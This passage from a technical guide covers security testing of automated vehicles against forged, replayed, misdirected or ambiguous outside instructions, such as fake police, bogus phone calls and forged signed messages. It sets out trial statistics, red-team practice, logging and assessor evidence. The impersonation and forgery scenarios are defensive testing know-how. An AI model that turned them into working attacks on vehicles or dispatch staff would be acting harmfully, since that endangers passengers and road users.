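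The guidance isn't final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026) reports that its drafters worked through nearly 60 change requests and aimed for adoption in March 2027, so designers should check the wording again then. A second phase, due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, includes remote assistance, connectivity and road safety agents, with new drafts due by January 2029. This phase would be a good opportunity to add a requirement for authentication. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on emergency responders.

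Japan's representative told the forum that the UN regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Some of its requirements have no specific provision for assessing them, according to a British paper from September 2026. Each manufacturer therefore has to propose its own tests and limits and persuade an authority that they are adequate.

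### A test plan

A complete plan tests every channel with five kinds of instruction. These include misdirected instructions, which are genuine but meant for another vehicle or place, and ambiguous instructions, which are unclear even to a careful person.

| Channel | Genuine | Forged | Replayed | Misdirected | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed radio message | Current signal timing | Timing with a homemade certificate | Timing recorded ten minutes ago | Timing for the next junction | Message indicates green, cameras detect red |
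| Server feed | Closure from the road agency | Closure moved to another road by an intruder | Last week's list of closures | Closure of the opposite carriageway | Closed road with traffic still using it |
| Police at the roadside | Marked car with lights and siren | Private car with a light bar | Siren recording from a loudspeaker | Police stopping the car in front | Half-hidden officer waving |
| Telephone call | Officer with a current incident | Caller with an invented incident number | Caller quoting yesterday's incident | Officer reading out the wrong plate | Caller asking staff to "move the car" without saying where |
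| Electronic stop command | Valid command for this taxi | Command signed with the wrong key | Command that the taxi has already obeyed | Command for another taxi | Two valid commands that conflict |

*Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, sets out a method for developing scenarios with emergency vehicles and police, which testers can build on for the roadside row. Tests with fake police should take place on a closed course, since impersonating an officer on a public road is often a crime. Before making fake telephone calls, testers should warn the dispatch centre so that nobody sends a real patrol.

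The tester then has to define what counts as a failure. The vehicle fails if it doesn't begin the right response to a genuine instruction in time. It can pull over for a convincing fake police car without failing, but it fails if it unlocks its doors for that car's driver.

The limits below are illustrative and reflect the earlier estimates of harm.

| Action | Genuine instructions missed | False instructions obeyed |
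|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 1% | 5%, counting only signals that a careful driver would not take for police, such as a tow truck's amber lights |
| Reroute around a closure | 5% | 5% |
| Use a road again after an early reopening | 5% | 0.1% |
| Unlock the doors or hand over control | 5% not done within two minutes | 0.1% |
| Halt the fleet | 5% not done within two minutes | 0.1% |

A vehicle passes only if it meets both limits for an action. The table doesn't work for ambiguous instructions, because they may have no single right answer. Testers can instead record whether the vehicle chose the more cautious option and contacted staff, then ask experienced officers whether the response was acceptable.

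German rules also require test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than one driven by a person. To make that comparison for police stops, testers would need to put ordinary drivers through the same scenarios and count how many stop for an impostor or miss a real officer.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the true failure rate is f and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

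(1 − f)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1%, the probability of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if the plan allows one failure |
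|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The AFGBV requires at least three combinations of conditions for each scenario that the manufacturer's analysis identifies as dangerous. Three trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 63%. Three trials are enough to find a gross defect but not to support a claim about rare errors.

The tester must choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose a company plans 299 trials, has one failure, and then extends the series to 473 because the table allows one failure in 473 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this improvised test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the company changes the software after a failure, it has to restart the trials.

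A good system can also fail the test by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. The longer plan of 473 trials with one allowed failure mainly protects the manufacturer, because it lowers this system's chance of failing the test to 8%.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If ten officers each give the same hand signal 30 times, and the software either recognises an officer's style or doesn't, the test has only ten independent trials, not 300. Ten successes show only that the failure rate is below 26%. Using 300 combinations of officer, uniform, weather, light and street is better, even if many are simulated. The AFGBV allows simulation as long as the manufacturer has compared the simulator with a representative set of real tests and found no significant difference.

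Testing more combinations raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Leaving out the ambiguous column, the plan has 20 combinations of channel and instruction, or 6,000 trials at 300 each. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 20, there would be a 63% chance of at least one lucky pass. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, the tester needs about 600 trials in each.

The testing workload is manageable. Running 1,200 roadside trials at ten minutes each takes 200 hours, or five weeks on one closed course. A computer can run 3,000 tests of signature checks in 25 minutes, at two a second. Testing human staff is harder, because 3,000 fake telephone calls of five minutes each would take 250 hours and disrupt the operations centre. If the software instead keeps a door locked until somebody has recorded a call-back, testers can check that lock thousands of times automatically and use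 a few hundred calls to test whether staff make the call-back. Mixed in with real calls over a year, 300 fake calls would come to about six a week.

### Why the calculation doesn't cover an adaptive attacker

These limits describe the average failure rate in trials like the tester's. They work for genuine instructions, because real officers don't look for gestures the car will miss. Attackers look for weak points, so the limits don't work for attacks.

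Suppose there are 1,000 ways to forge an order and one of them always works. A tester who tries 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it, and would correctly report that the average failure rate is below 1%. But an attacker who finds the method that works can use it every time and succeed 100% of the time. More random trials would help only if they included that method, and the attacker may invent one that wasn't on the tester's list.

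Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each forgery had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts without being noticed would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limits on failed attempts, and alarms that somebody follows up, therefore matter as much as the failure rate of a single check.

The best available test is for the company to pay a red team, a group of specialists, to attack its system. The team should get the design documents, a spare vehicle and an ordinary employee's login, because a determined attacker may obtain all three. It should also be allowed to attack through several channels at once, for example by having one member jam the radio at a junction while another phones the operations centre.

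Testers should report the result as a measure of effort, not a percentage. "Four people worked for six weeks with 20,000 euros of equipment and could stop individual cars but not unlock them" is a useful finding. It doesn't prove that a better team would fail, and it goes out of date when the software changes or somebody publishes a new attack. If the team found nothing, the assessor should ask how much access it had.

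### What the vehicle has to record

Logs show what happened in service, which matters more under rules that rely on monitoring. The German and EU requirements differ considerably.

| | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|
| When the vehicle records data | On occasions listed in the road traffic act, such as accidents | At 17 kinds of event, such as a collision or a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition |
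| Instructions from outside | The command as sent, with its source, destination and transmission time | Requests and inputs from a remote operator |
| Protection | Access control and cryptography | Protection against manipulation, such as a tamper-resistant design |

The German list is much better for investigating a forgery because it includes the command and its source. None of the 17 events on the EU list is a police instruction or a radio message. If a taxi pulls over for flashing lights as part of normal driving, the EU regulation may not require a record of why. EU timestamps also only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to detect a message that someone replayed half a second later.

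Under both sets of rules, a vehicle that rejects a false command may not have to record it if there is no other incident, although a series of rejected commands could be the first sign of an attack. The AFGBV also lets only the federal motor transport authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) and the authority responsible for the operating area use the data stored under it, and only to check compliance with the approval. Operators therefore need their own security log, within the limits of data-protection law.

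That log can't hold every message, because at 1,000 radio messages a second and 301 bytes each, a car would collect 26 gigabytes a day. It could keep the last ten minutes, about 180 megabytes, and save them permanently when a message changes the car's behaviour or fails a check. The car needs to limit the number of saved recordings per sender, because an attacker could otherwise send enough bad messages to overwrite the evidence of an earlier attack.

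For each instruction that leads to an action, the log should contain the original message or recording, the result of every check, the software version, the response and the name of anyone who approved it. Regularly copying the log to a server that the operations staff can't edit protects it from dishonest employees as well as intruders.

### What an assessor should ask for

Alongside the threat analysis, an assessor should ask for this evidence:

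| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Complete test results | Every trial, including failures and abandoned runs, with the software version |
| Instruction logs | Ten recent stops, chosen by the assessor, that staff can trace from the first signal to the car's release |
| Police confirmations | The share of real stops that a police force later confirmed as its own |
| Telephone tests | How many fake callers succeeded, and whether the stored dispatch numbers still work |
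| Key-compromise drill | The time until the last car rejects a stolen key |
| Red-team report | The team's access, budget and time, what it achieved, and proof that the company fixed it |
| Update policy | Which tests the company repeats after each change to the software |

Companies are more likely to have a written plan for a stolen key than to have practised it. In a drill, the assessor tells staff without warning that one roadside unit's signing key has been stolen. Staff have to find out which messages were signed with the key, tell the road agency, block the key and get the new blocklist to every car. The assessor then broadcasts a harmless test message signed with that key and counts the cars that still accept it.

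The average time to receive the blocklist can be misleading. Suppose 2,910 of a fleet's 3,000 taxis receive it within ten minutes, but the other 90 are parked underground without a signal and receive it six hours later. The average is about 20 minutes, yet some of those 90 cars could leave the garage and act on a forged message before they update. A simple remedy is to make each car fetch the latest list before it starts a trip. In Europe, where the credential system can't revoke a roadside unit's certificates, the drill tests the operator's own blocklist.

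A second drill should cover theft of the operator's own signing key, which is harder to replace because every car relies on it. Staff have to introduce a new key without using the stolen one to authorise it, and the cars must still accept genuine orders during the change. If the operator has never tried this on real vehicles, the assessor should treat its claimed recovery time as a guess.

An assessor's power to require all this depends on the country. In Germany, the KBA can test a vehicle, which the manufacturer provides free of charge, to check whether it has the security measures described in the documents. It also involves the federal cybersecurity agency in reviewing the security plan. After approval, the KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms. Elsewhere, a city or a customer may have to write the same rights into a permit or contract before the first car arrives.
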